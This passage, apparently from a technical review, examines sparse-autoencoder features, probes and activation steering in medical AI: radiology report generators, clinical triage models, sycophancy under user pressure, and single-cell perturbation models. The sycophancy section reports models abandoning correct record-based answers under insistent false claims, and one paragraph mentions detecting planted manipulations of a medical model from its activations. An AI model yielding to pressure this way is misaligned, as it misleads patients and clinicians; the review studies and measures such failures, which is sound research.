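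Because the language model has learned which phrases usually occur together in reports, it can produce a plausible sentence that the image does not support. GREEN, an automatic scoring model, compares a generated report with the radiologist's and counts the clinically significant errors. In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) applied it to another generator, RadVLM, on 3,314 chest X-rays. GREEN counted 5,305 false findings and 7,888 missed ones, or about 1.6 and 2.4 per report, along with 1,040 wrong locations and 881 wrong severities. Some of the findings counted as false may be real ones that the radiologist left out.

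Report generators also refer to earlier scans that do not exist, with phrases such as "no interval change". Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*, trace this to the training data. More than 76% of the training reports in MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays, mention earlier examinations, so a model learns to write comparisons even when it receives only one image. A false "stable" can delay treatment, and a false "worsening" can lead to unnecessary procedures. Developers can retrain a model on reports without comparisons, but it can then no longer make them when an earlier scan exists.

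### Finding and labelling sparse features

*An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAE-Rad, a system that builds reports directly from sparse features. Its SAE has 49,152 features and was trained on the embeddings of an X-ray encoder. A general-purpose language model described each feature using the radiologists' reports for the images that activated it most. For a new X-ray, the language model combined the descriptions of the active features into a report. SAE-Rad scored 37.2 on a measure of factual agreement with radiologists' reports, compared with 50.4 for MAIRA-2. In later work, *CXR-LanIC* (2025), which cites SAE-Rad, used sparse features in an interpretable classifier for chest X-rays, and Bouzid and colleagues used an SAE to inspect MAIRA-2.

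Bouzid and colleagues took activations from layer 15, the middle of the language model, and trained an SAE with 16,384 features, of which 256 are active on an average token. They used a Matryoshka SAE, which must reconstruct each activation $\mathbf{h}$ several times with growing parts of its dictionary. Apart from a small term that discourages unused features, its training minimises

$$\sum_j \bigl\|\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}_{1:m_j}\bigr\|^2,$$

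where $\hat{\mathbf{h}}_{1:m_j}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m_j$ features only. The design should push broad concepts into the early features and keep them from splitting into fragments. The team discovered afterwards that they had accidentally reversed the sizes of the groups, which seems to have made the features slightly less interpretable.

GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, labelled the features automatically. For each one it received 50 text excerpts, half from places where the feature was strongly active and half from places where it was inactive, and wrote a short description of the difference. It then used this description to predict whether the feature was active in up to 200 new excerpts. The detection score, F1, combines precision $P$, the share of its positive predictions that were right, with recall $R$, the share of active excerpts that it found:

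$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If GPT-4o predicts activity in 120 excerpts, and those 120 include 90 of the 100 active excerpts, then precision is $P=0.75$, recall is $R=0.90$ and $F_1\approx0.82$. Guessing on a balanced set gives an $F_1$ of about 0.5.

Only 288 features, or 1.8%, scored above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5. The best labels cover surgical clips (0.96), pigtail catheters (0.95), signs of chronic obstructive lung disease (0.94) and emphysema (0.92). Others concern wording, such as the use of "possible", or changes since an earlier scan. Many of these concepts are more specific than the 14 standard categories that researchers use to score chest X-ray reports.

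However, the team never gave GPT-4o the images, because its ability to interpret X-rays is doubtful. The SAE also received little image data, since the team kept only the last of the 1,369 vectors for each image. In one published example with three images, 176 of the 4,348 positions remain, and all but three of them are text. A feature labelled "pleural effusion" may therefore respond more to the words in a report than to the fluid in the image.

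A label can also score well and still be wrong. To show GPT-4o where a feature was active, the researchers put double square brackets around the token. GPT-4o then labelled one feature as the presence of image tags in double brackets, and this label scored 0.91. But the brackets were the researchers' markup, and MAIRA-2 never received them. The feature is probably active at the position of an image.

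### Good reconstruction does not validate a label

Researchers often judge an SAE by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the activations that its reconstructions reproduce:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\|\mathbf{h}_i-\hat{\mathbf{h}}_i\|^2}{\sum_i\|\mathbf{h}_i-\bar{\mathbf{h}}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation. No label appears in this formula, so exchanging the names "liver" and "spleen" leaves $R^2$ unchanged.

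Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, give the clearest evidence that an SAE can reconstruct embeddings accurately even when its features carry little meaning. They trained SAEs on embeddings of 909,873 CT and MRI slices from two models, the biomedical BiomedParse and the general-purpose DINOv3. Reconstruction $R^2$ reached 0.941 for BiomedParse, but it also reached 0.915 for an untrained copy of BiomedParse with random weights. Classifiers that used the untrained copy's sparse features to identify anatomy had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.65, compared with 0.907 for the trained model's full embeddings. DINOv3 had a lower $R^2$ than BiomedParse, at most 0.841, yet its full embeddings classified anatomy slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.912.

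Ten sparse features recovered 87.8% of BiomedParse's classification performance. If that is a ratio of AUROC values, the ten features scored about 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5, so they would keep roughly 73% of the embedding's advantage over chance. The tasks involve recognising anatomy, and the dataset excludes pathological cases, so the result does not show that ten features would be enough to detect disease.

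To test the labels, Wesp and colleagues had a medical vision-language model describe 100 selected features each for DINOv3 and BiomedParse, based on the images that activated each feature most strongly. A separate run of the same model then had to pick each feature's description out of five options. It chose correctly for 83 DINOv3 features and 70 BiomedParse features, compared with the 20 expected from guessing, so the labels contain information about the images. But the four wrong options came at random from other features and could concern a different body part or type of scan, so the model could pick the right label even if it was too broad.

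Reusing an SAE on a new model raises the same difficulty. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of medical models whose answers change when a user rewords a question, applies an SAE trained on a general-purpose Gemma model to MedGemma, a related medical model. The SAE leaves only 0.54% of the variance unexplained, but a label that fits a feature in the Gemma model would still need to be tested again in MedGemma.

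### Steering MAIRA-2

If a feature's label is right and the feature influences the report, strengthening it should change the matching part of the report and nothing else. Bouzid and colleagues tested this with 67 features on 7,906 X-ray studies. They multiplied each feature's direction by 10 and added it to the layer's activations at every token. GPT-4o then compared the steered report with the original and scored changes to the target concept and all other changes separately, each from 0 to 1. Scores above 0.1 counted as a change. The team chose features with good labels and added some frequently active ones that had seemed to steer better in early tests, so the results approximate a best case.

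Even so, reports rarely changed in the target alone. The most successful feature, labelled clear lungs, changed only its target in 11.3% of reports. The feature for pleural effusion changed both the target and something else in 27.4%. For the features labelled rib fractures, scoliosis and telephone notification of findings, more than half of the reports changed in other ways while the target hardly changed. In about 35% of cases across all features, nothing changed. Some of these are not failures, since adding an effusion to a report that already mentions one would be redundant.

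| Label of the strengthened feature | What changed in one report | On-target score | Off-target score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lungs | A suspected pneumonia became clear lungs | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Change since earlier imaging | Two effusions became new, and congestion became slightly worse than before | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Pleural effusion | A small effusion appeared, and a possible infection became possible lung collapse | 1.0 | 0.2 |
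| Pacemaker leads | A pacemaker appeared, and the tip of a feeding tube moved from the stomach to the heart | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Telephone notification | Air around the right lung and a second effusion appeared | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Scoliosis | Sarcoidosis and surgical wires appeared | 0.0 | 0.5 |

The first two rows have perfect scores, but in one the new report leaves out a suspected pneumonia, and in the other it adds comparisons that the original report did not make. GPT-4o compared only the two texts, without access to the X-ray, so the scores measure whether a feature is steerable, not whether the new report is correct.

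The experiment also does not explain why so much else changed. The features may mix several concepts, or adding a vector of this size at every token may disturb the model whatever the vector's direction. Adding random vectors of the same length would help distinguish these explanations. Subtracting a feature's direction worked best for the same features as adding it (rank correlation 0.90), but subtraction is not ablation, because it removes the same amount even where the feature is inactive.

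### Steering to reduce errors

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues chose features by their effect on errors instead of by label. They set one feature at a time to zero while a model wrote 100 validation reports, and counted the errors with GREEN. They marked a feature for suppression if removing it reduced one type of error, and for strengthening if removing it increased the errors. To generate the final reports, they set the features marked for suppression to zero, doubled those marked for strengthening, and applied only a fraction of the resulting change to the activations. For RadVLM the fraction was 0.2, so suppressing a feature removed a fifth of its contribution.

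The average GREEN score rose on all three report generators they tested, from 27.7% to 28.8% for RadVLM. But RadVLM's significant errors also rose, from 15,379 to 16,014. Missed findings fell by 654 and false findings increased by 1,112. The score can rise along with the errors because of its formula,

$$\text{GREEN}=\frac{M}{M+E},$$

where $M$ is the number of findings that match the radiologist's report and $E$ the number of significant errors. A report with two matches, four missed findings and one false finding scores 2/7, or 0.29. If steering recovers one missed finding and adds two false ones, the score becomes 3/9, or 0.33, although the errors have risen from five to six. Even with three new false findings the score would be 0.30.

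Nooralahzadeh and colleagues interpret the extra false findings as a by-product of more complete reports, which repeat some stock phrases. They also note that several other automatic measures improved. On a second dataset, IU-Xray, missed findings fell by 850 and total errors by 713, which supports their view. Whether the trade-off on the first dataset is worthwhile depends on which findings the model recovered and which it invented. The totals do not distinguish a missed collapsed lung from a harmless remark about heart size.

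Li and colleagues targeted only the false comparisons. They took pairs of reports on the same image, one with references to earlier scans and one without, and computed the difference between the model's activations for the two. They sorted these differences into classes such as "improved" and "worsened" and found the main direction of each class. They then made the directions perpendicular to one another and averaged them. The average is meant to keep the comparison style shared by all classes and cancel the medical content.

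The mathematics does not guarantee this, so the method has to be judged by its results. Making a second direction perpendicular to the first removes what the two have in common. For the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0.8,\,0.6)$, the procedure gives $(0.71,\,0.71)$ in one order and $(0.99,\,-0.14)$ in the other, which are 53 degrees apart.

The results differ between models. In BiomedGPT, steering lowered a classifier's score for false comparisons from 0.237 to 0.189 and raised agreement with radiologists on 14 standard findings from 0.224 to 0.321. Random vectors did not reduce the comparisons in this way, so the effect depends on the vector's direction. In a second model, the same method slightly increased the classifier's score. Steering had no effect on a third, LLaVA-Med, which Li and colleagues attribute to the way it combines images with text. But LLaVA-Med's unsteered reports contained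 almost no comparison phrases, so there was little to remove.

Removing comparisons can also remove real findings. In one published example, the radiologist reported pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) and small effusions. BiomedGPT's original report described the edema as progressing and the effusions as large. The steered report corrected the size of the effusions but omitted the edema.

Radiologists could judge whether such exchanges help patients, but none of these 2026 studies reports asking them to assess feature labels or steered reports, and no other 2026 preprint seems to have done so. Wesp and colleagues call expert evaluation a key next step. In the earlier SAE-Rad study, one radiologist checked 165 sentences from 30 reports by three systems and found significant errors about half as often in SAE-Rad's. That comparison covered finished reports from unsteered models and is too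 small to establish how reliable the feature labels are.

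## Clinical triage by language models that encode a hazard but miss it

Triage sorts patients by how urgently they need care. A small language model can miss a hazard in a patient's message even when a linear probe detects it in the model's activations with few errors. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried four methods of correcting such misses by changing the activations, and the best corrected fewer than a quarter. Part of the gap they found between the probe's results and the model's answers comes from how they scored the answers, although a triage answer looks easier to score than a radiology report because it either recommends action or does not.

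### The cases and the size of the gap

The study used 400 short cases. Basu, a physician, wrote 200 of them, 132 with a hazard and 68 benign. The other 200 are anonymised messages from Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and only 12 of those contain a hazard. Three board-certified physicians labelled every case independently and settled disagreements by consensus. The hazards range from anaphylaxis and overdoses in children to lapsed prescriptions and privacy concerns.

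The team tested Steerling-8B, a model from Guide Labs that routes its computation through named concepts, and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a general-purpose model that Alibaba released in 2024. Each model received a message, assessed whether it contained a hazard and recommended an action in free text. A program searched the answer for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor" and counted the hazard as detected if the answer contained any of them.

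Steerling-8B detected 51 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 35.4% (95% confidence interval 28.0% to 43.5%). Its specificity, the share of benign cases it did not flag, was 69.5% (63.8% to 74.7%). It therefore flagged benign cases (30.5%) almost as often as hazards, which is hardly better than chance. Qwen detected 65 hazards, a sensitivity of 45.1% (37.1% to 53.4%), with a specificity of 84.4% (79.5% to 88.3%).

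A linear probe on Qwen's activations did much better, with an AUROC that peaked at 0.982 (0.968 to 0.993) in layer 23, close to the end of the network. Basu and colleagues subtract Qwen's sensitivity of 0.451 and report a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model encodes and what it outputs. But the two metrics aren't directly comparable, because AUROC covers every threshold and depends on the benign cases, while sensitivity applies to one threshold and ignores them. A model that flagged every message would have a sensitivity of 100%, and the gap would disappear. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The probe classified 385 of the 400 cases correctly, and Qwen's answers were correct for 281, a difference of 26 percentage points.

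Some of that difference comes from the phrase search, which did not count "contact the patient's healthcare provider", a phrase Qwen often used. With a refined list of phrases, Qwen's sensitivity rose to 72.9%, or 105 hazards. So Qwen had already recommended action for at least 40 of the 79 hazards that the steering experiments treated as missed.

Free text is hard to score even with better tools. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models on vignettes from an earlier study of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service. On the four clear emergencies, the models recommended too little urgency in 17% of answers when they had to choose a lettered option and in 50% when they wrote freely. In every free-text failure, the model recommended same-day care, which the judges recorded as a visit within 24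 to 48 hours.

The probe's score may also overstate how well Qwen encodes danger. The published probe results pool Basu's own vignettes, two-thirds of which contain a hazard, with real messages, of which only 6% do. The source of a case is therefore a confounder, like the hospital in a pathology dataset. A rule that flagged every vignette and no real message would have an AUROC of 0.83 without using any information about the patient. The probe also reached 0.96 at layer 0, before the network has done most of its processing, which suggests that vocabulary alone separates most of the cases.

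### Four attempts to correct the answers

Steerling-8B was designed for this kind of correction. From an activation $\mathbf{h}$ it computes a strength $a_c$ between 0 and 1 for each of 33,732 concepts, then adds up the concepts' vectors $\mathbf{e}_c$ in proportion:

$$a_c=\sigma(\mathbf{w}_c\cdot\mathbf{h}+b_c),\qquad \mathbf{f}=\sum_c a_c\,\mathbf{e}_c.$$

To steer the model, a researcher replaces some of the $a_c$ with chosen values. Guide Labs presents this in *scaling inherently interpretable language models* as a way to correct behaviour without retraining. Basu and colleagues changed the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard. They got what they consider their best result by setting these concepts to zero, although this should have weakened any sign of danger. It corrected 17 missed hazards but lost 25 correct detections. Setting 20 random concepts to zero had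 much the same effect ($p=0.84$). The concepts probably carried too little information to be useful, since their average strength was almost the same in detected hazards (0.053) as in missed ones (0.051).

The team trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 14 of Qwen, in the middle of the network. Of the autoencoder's 16,384 features, 3,695 differed significantly between hazardous and benign cases. When the team fixed the 20 features most strongly associated with hazards at their average strength in detected hazards, or at twice that strength, no model output changed.

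Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. Another possible cause is the SAE itself, which was trained on only 62,662 activations, fewer than four per feature. About 1,455 of its features were active on each token, compared with 30 per tile in the pathology SAE of Kim and colleagues. The team also chose features that separate hazards from benign cases, not detected hazards from missed ones, so these features may already have been near the target strength in the missed hazards. A result of exactly zero is still surprising, because adding a random vector at a later layer changed 14 answers. It would be useful to check whether the SAE edit altered Qwen's word probabilities at all. In general-purpose tests, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) found that SAE steering works substantially better than an earlier benchmark had suggested, though still not as well as prompting.

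The team's third method began with the logit lens, which converts an intermediate activation into word scores as if the network ended at that layer. Words such as "emergency" and "ambulance" never ranked near the top, averaging 13,380 out of 152,064 even in the last layer of detected cases. These low ranks are weak evidence about hazards, because the lens predicts the first word of the answer and few answers begin with "ambulance". The ranks differed most between detected and missed hazards at layer 22, so the team took the difference between the two groups' mean activations there, scaled it to length 1 and added it with strength $\alpha$.

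Basu and colleagues call this activation patching. Their remaining method, the truthfulness separator vector (TSV), does the same one layer later. The table gives results for all four methods with 95% confidence intervals. The denominators for Steerling-8B are smaller because the team scored concept steering only on Basu's vignettes.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
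|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85, 20.0% (12.8–29.8) | 25 of 47, 53.2% (38.7–67.1) |
| Random concepts set to zero (Steerling-8B) | 26 of 85, 30.6% (21.6–41.2) | 29 of 47, 61.7% (47.0–74.6) |
| 20 SAE features fixed (Qwen) | 0 of 79, 0% (0–4.6) | 0 of 65, 0% (0–5.6) |
| Activation patching, $\alpha=1$ (Qwen) | 6 of 79, 7.6% (3.5–15.6) | 6 of 65, 9.2% (4.3–18.7) |
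| Activation patching, $\alpha=5$ (Qwen) | 16 of 79, 20.3% (12.9–30.4) | 5 of 65, 7.7% (3.3–16.8) |
| TSV, $\alpha=1$ (Qwen) | 5 of 79, 6.3% (2.7–14.0) | 5 of 65, 7.7% (3.3–16.8) |
| TSV, $\alpha=10$ (Qwen) | 19 of 79, 24.1% (16.0–34.5) | 4 of 65, 6.2% (2.4–14.8) |

At its highest strength, the TSV raised the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80. The direction seems to matter, since at $\alpha=5$ steering with the TSV added a net 10 detections, while steering with a random vector removed a net 6. The team ran out of computing time before running the random control at $\alpha=10$. It also derived the direction from the same 144 hazards it used to test the steering, which favours the method.

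More seriously, the study does not report how steering changed Qwen's answers to the 256 benign cases. A vector that made Qwen write "call your doctor" in every answer would correct all 79 misses and lose no detections, but it would also raise a false alarm on every benign case.

### Why a probe can succeed where steering fails

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first encodes the hazard, and the model recommends action only if the second exceeds 3. A missed hazard has the activation $(2,1)$, a detected hazard $(2,4)$ and a benign message $(0,1)$. A probe on the first coordinate separates hazards from benign messages perfectly, but increasing that coordinate never changes an answer because the output depends only on the second.

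Subtracting the missed hazard from the detected one gives $(0,3)$, so the steering direction is $(0,1)$. At strength 1 the missed hazard moves to $(2,2)$ and the answer stays the same, because the effect appears only past the threshold. At strength 3 it moves to $(2,4)$ and the model recommends action. But the same push moves the benign message to $(0,4)$ and causes a false alarm, because a constant vector contains no information about which patient is in danger. In Qwen, the cosine between the TSV and the direction from benign to hazardous cases is 0.50 (an angle of 60 degrees), so these two directions overlap more than in this example.

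Steering can also act at the wrong place in the text. Basu and colleagues trained the probe on activations averaged over the whole input but added the TSV only at the last token. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) compared probes at different text positions in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen3-8B, using 60 vignettes. Probes on the patient description identified emergencies with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. At the token just before the model chose a multiple-choice letter, the AUROC fell to 0.87 in the smaller Gemma, 0.84 in the larger one and 0.53, close to chance, in Qwen3-8B.

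Even so, Qwen3-8B chose an acceptable letter for 75% of the vignettes, so information about urgency must have reached the answer in a form or at a layer that the probe missed. The team also ablated features and added a steering vector in the smaller Gemma, and at most two of 60 answers changed. This comes closest to replicating the triage study's negative result, although the edits targeted the effect of the answer format rather than missed hazards.

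A miscalibrated output threshold can produce a similar gap even when the information reaches the model's output scores. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 logical conclusions followed from their premises. It answered "yes" every time and was right for half of them, while a probe had an AUROC of 0.964. But the difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, and fitting a single threshold to that difference raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Basu and colleagues did not compare Qwen's probabilities for escalating and for reassuring, so part of its gap could have the same cause. However, free-text triage is much less constrained than a yes-or-no logic task, and no single threshold determines what a whole paragraph says.

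Triage thresholds also depend on how one weighs the errors. If a missed emergency costs $r$ times as much as an unnecessary referral, a patient with probability $p$ of an emergency should go to hospital when $rp>1-p$, that is, when

$$p>\frac{1}{1+r}.$$

For $r=5$ the threshold is about 17%. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked recent models for this probability and, in a separate query, for a decision. The probabilities ranked cases with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.99, while ChatGPT Health had recognised only 48% of the emergencies in the earlier study. When they told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind that service, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies sent to hospital rose by roughly 50% without more unnecessary referrals. These emergencies are all variants of four vignettes.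 GPT-5-mini hardly responded to this instruction when its reasoning was turned off, so the instruction might not help an older 7-billion-parameter model like Qwen 2.5.

Newer models still sometimes fail to act on what they recognise. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on oncology cases. In 3.1% to 9.1% of items, their reasoning named the correct next step but their final decision did not follow it. *Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026) tested 12 models on patient records that develop over time. The median F1 score for recognising evidence was 48%, while the median score for choosing the next action was 12%. Both papers compare parts of a model's written output, so they do not show what its activations encode. Their results are also not directly comparable with Qwen's gap, because the tasks differ.

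### Steering against false claims and pressure

Steering has worked better against sycophancy, the tendency to give up a correct answer when the user disagrees. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues, 2026) tested steering on questions about 200 reconstructed hospital records. Each conversation began with a neutral question, followed by four increasingly insistent messages that contradicted the record.

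The method edits a few attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens. To find them, the team looked for heads whose outputs distinguished answers faithful to the record from answers that gave in, and kept only those whose removal affected the behaviour. While the model writes, the output $\mathbf{h}$ of each head becomes

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+\alpha\,s\,\rho(t)\,\sigma\,\mathbf{v}.$$

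The vector $\mathbf{v}$ points from the unfaithful answers to the faithful ones, $\sigma$ is the head's usual variation, and $\rho(t)$ weakens the push after the first few words. The factor $s$, between 0 and 1, comes from a detector that checks the user's latest message for false claims or pressure. The detector triggered on only about 4% of normal questions for false claims and 2% for pressure.

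MedGemma-1.5-4B, a medical model, gave in during 570 of 600 conversations without steering. With steering, it held out longer in 551 of the 600 and gave in sooner in 12. The general-purpose Gemma-3-12B held out longer in 487 and gave in sooner in 48. A model that held out longer may still have given in before the end of the conversation. Further tests checked whether the steered models still accepted valid corrections, and MedGemma rejected information from the record in two of 100.

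The questions were often simple, such as which hospital department had treated the patient, and the pressure followed a script. Another language model judged the answers, although three reviewers with research experience in medical AI preferred the same response in all 18 comparisons they saw. Larger models may not need steering. In a smaller test on ten records, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 5 never gave in to the pressure without it.

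Tripathi and colleagues had an easier task than Basu and colleagues. The correct answer was in the record, and the model had usually given it already, so steering only had to stop the model from withdrawing it. In triage, the model must escalate some messages and reassure the senders of others, and no constant vector can do both. Directions derived from clinical concepts can help with such distinctions. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) used them in Qwen and Gemma models to improve the sorting of diagnoses into the chapters of a standard coding system and to bring outputs closer to clinicians' preferences. Developers can also train a steering effect into the weights, which Basu and colleagues suggest but did not test. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, did this for short general-knowledge questions and reduced hallucination by about 30% to 40%.

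### The probe as an alarm

A hazard probe could gate triage steering, so that the model is steered only on messages the probe flags. Basu and colleagues propose an alternative in which the probe sends flagged cases to a clinician and the model is left unchanged. Their probe made 15 errors on the 400 cases, so it found at least 129 of the 144 hazards and raised at most 15 false alarms. Qwen detected 80 of the hazards with the strongest TSV steering. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) takes a related approach and translates activations into text. A judge given this text caught planted manipulations of a medical model more often than one given only the model's answers.

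The study's mix of cases makes an alarm look more precise than it would be in practice, because 36% of the cases contain a hazard. The share of alarms that are real depends on the sensitivity $s$, the specificity $q$ and the prevalence $\pi$, the share of messages with a hazard:

$$\text{share of real alarms}=\frac{s\pi}{s\pi+(1-q)(1-\pi)}.$$

The table shows how an alarm with an assumed sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 95% would perform on 1,000 messages. The values were chosen to give an accuracy slightly below the probe's 96% on the study's mix of messages.

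| Prevalence | Hazards caught | Hazards missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36%, as in the whole study | 324 | 36 | 32 | 91% |
| 6%, as in the real messages | 54 | 6 | 47 | 53% |
| 1% | 9 | 1 | about 50 | 15% |

At 6% prevalence, a clinician would read 101 messages instead of 1,000 and find 54 of the 60 hazards, which could be worthwhile for a busy clinic. A higher threshold would mean fewer false alarms but more missed hazards. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) treats false alarms and missed hazards as separate risks, so a clinic could set a limit on one and measure the other. Qwen's own answers to the real messages flagged three of the 12 hazards and raised 18 false alarms, so 14% of its alarms were real.

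The probe may not perform as assumed on real messages, and 12 hazards are too few to tell. Even if it caught 11 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 65% to 99%. Probes can also fail on unfamiliar data. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), which detects hallucinations from activations, reports limited robustness when its probe is applied to another dataset and warns of a false sense of safety in medicine.

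An alarm that uses only the words of the message might do nearly as well as the triage probe, because the probe already scored 0.96 at layer 0. Such an alarm would also work with models whose activations are not accessible. When Villuri and colleagues had small models write out conclusions, ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length and format, predicted errors on new kinds of problems at least as well as probes did.

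## Single-cell models and the prediction of gene perturbations

Single-cell foundation models learn from measurements of gene activity in individual cells, and biologists hope to use them to predict how a cell changes when a gene is switched off. Laboratories can test these predictions by switching off the gene in real cells, and in such tests simple statistical baselines do about as well as most of the foundation models. Studies of the models' activations suggest one reason. The models encode which genes tend to be active together, but researchers have found little evidence that they encode which genes control which others.

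### What Geneformer and scGPT learn

A gene expression profile lists how much RNA a cell contains from each of thousands of genes. Geneformer receives the profile as a list of genes, ranked by how strongly the cell expresses each one relative to that gene's usual level. Its developers trained it to name hidden genes from the rest of the list, although *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) describes the task as predicting the next gene. scGPT receives gene names and expression values, and learns to predict values that its developers hid. These tasks all reward a model for learning which genes occur together. Both models learned from at least 30 million cells, most of them unperturbed.

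Co-expression of this kind does not determine what an intervention will do. Suppose gene A activates gene B, so that their standardised expression levels satisfy

$$x_B=0.8\,x_A+\varepsilon,$$

where $x_A$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent and normally distributed with variances 1 and 0.36. Both genes then have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. If B activates A instead, with $x_A=0.8\,x_B+\varepsilon$, undisturbed cells look exactly the same. But if an experimenter holds A at −2, B falls to −1.6 on average under the first wiring and stays at 0 under the second. More data from undisturbed cells would not help to choose between the two.

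Perturbation experiments can use CRISPR interference (CRISPRi) to block the transcription of a chosen gene. This is called a knockdown, and sequencing measures how other genes respond to it. The most informative genes to knock down are often those for transcription factors, proteins that control the activity of other genes.

### Foundation models against simple baselines

The title of the 2025 benchmark by Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders states its finding: *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites three other benchmarks with similar results and adds its own comparison.

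They tested the decoder of STATE. In this system, a foundation model encodes unperturbed control cells as embeddings, and the decoder combines these with a learned vector for the gene to be switched off. They paired the decoder with three encoders (SE-600M, Tahoe-x1 and scGPT) and used CRISPRi data from four human cell lines. For each line, they trained the decoder on all knockdowns in the other three lines and some in the line itself, then tested it on the remaining knockdowns. The training data could therefore include knockdowns of the same genes in other cell lines.

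The metric is the Pearson delta correlation (PDC). It is the correlation across genes between the predicted and the measured change in expression:

$$\text{PDC}=\text{corr}\bigl(\hat{\mathbf{y}}-\hat{\boldsymbol{\mu}},\;\mathbf{y}-\boldsymbol{\mu}\bigr),$$

where $\mathbf{y}$ is the average profile of the perturbed cells, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is that of the control cells, and hats mark the model's predictions. The table gives averages over the four cell lines. A knockdown counts as far from training if the cosine distance between its measured response and every training response is above 0.5.

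| Predictor | All test knockdowns | Far from training |
|---|---|---|
| Mean training response | 0.257 | 0.073 |
| CPA, an older autoencoder | 0.384 | 0.117 |
| SE-600M with decoder | 0.374 | 0.093 |
| SE-600M, ridge regression | 0.377 | 0.148 |
| Tahoe-x1 with decoder | 0.438 | 0.140 |
| Tahoe-x1, ridge regression | 0.398 | 0.159 |
| scGPT with decoder | 0.337 | 0.071 |
| scGPT, ridge regression | 0.367 | 0.140 |

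Tahoe-x1 with the decoder beats every baseline on the full test, but its advantage over ridge regression, a form of linear regression, is 0.04 and disappears on the unfamiliar knockdowns. However, the regression uses the encoder's embedding of the control cells and the decoder's learned vectors for each gene. The comparison therefore tests whether the decoder's attention layers add anything, and is weak evidence about the value of the encoder. CPA and the mean response are the more independent baselines.

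The mean response predicts the same changes whichever gene is knocked down, yet it still scores 0.257. If many knockdowns disturb a cell in similar ways, a model can score well by learning that common disturbance. Zhang and colleagues credit Viñas Torné and colleagues with demonstrating this problem. PDC also ignores the size of the response. If the real changes in three genes are −2, 1 and 1, a model that predicts −1, 0.5 and 0.5 gets a perfect score.

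Other metrics can rank the same model very differently. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, trained scGPT with the STATE decoder on simulated cells. Its predictions matched the right perturbation with an accuracy of 0.962, and their correlation with the dominant responses was 0.704. But its average error over all genes was 0.855, against 0.606 for a baseline that always predicts the mean of the perturbed cells. The model therefore beats a simple baseline if a biologist needs to identify the perturbation, but not if they need to know the expression levels.

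### A narrow passage in the decoder

Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor results far from training to the first of the decoder's eight attention layers. Let $X_p$ be the output of that layer for perturbation $p$, with one row for each control cell. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into a sum of simpler ones, and the first of them is nearly the whole matrix:

$$X_p\approx\sigma_1\,\mathbf{u}_1\mathbf{v}_1^{\top}.$$

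The layer therefore adds almost the same direction $\mathbf{v}_1$ to every cell, scaled by the cell's entry in $\mathbf{u}_1$. For example, if $\mathbf{v}_1=(0.6,\,0.8)$, three cells might receive $(3,4)$, $(3.3,\,4.4)$ and $(2.7,\,3.6)$.

Keeping only this first term changed the mean PDC by at most 0.003 with SE-600M and Tahoe-x1, but lowered it from 0.337 to 0.265 with scGPT. Replacing the layer's output with a random direction eliminated the PDC with SE-600M and more than halved it with Tahoe-x1, while doing so in any later layer had little effect. The team also replaced one perturbation's direction with another's, using pairs that had dissimilar responses and that the model predicted well. The new prediction was closer to the measured response of the gene that supplied the direction in 90% of pairs with Tahoe-x1 and in all pairs with SE-600M. This steering relied on known answers, because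 the experimenters had already measured the effect of switching off the second gene.

Across perturbations, the directions lie in a small shared subspace. Projecting the layer's 328-dimensional output onto 4 to 32 fixed directions, estimated from the training perturbations, preserved the decoder's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the decoder predicts the response to a knockdown poorly when that response requires a direction outside this subspace.

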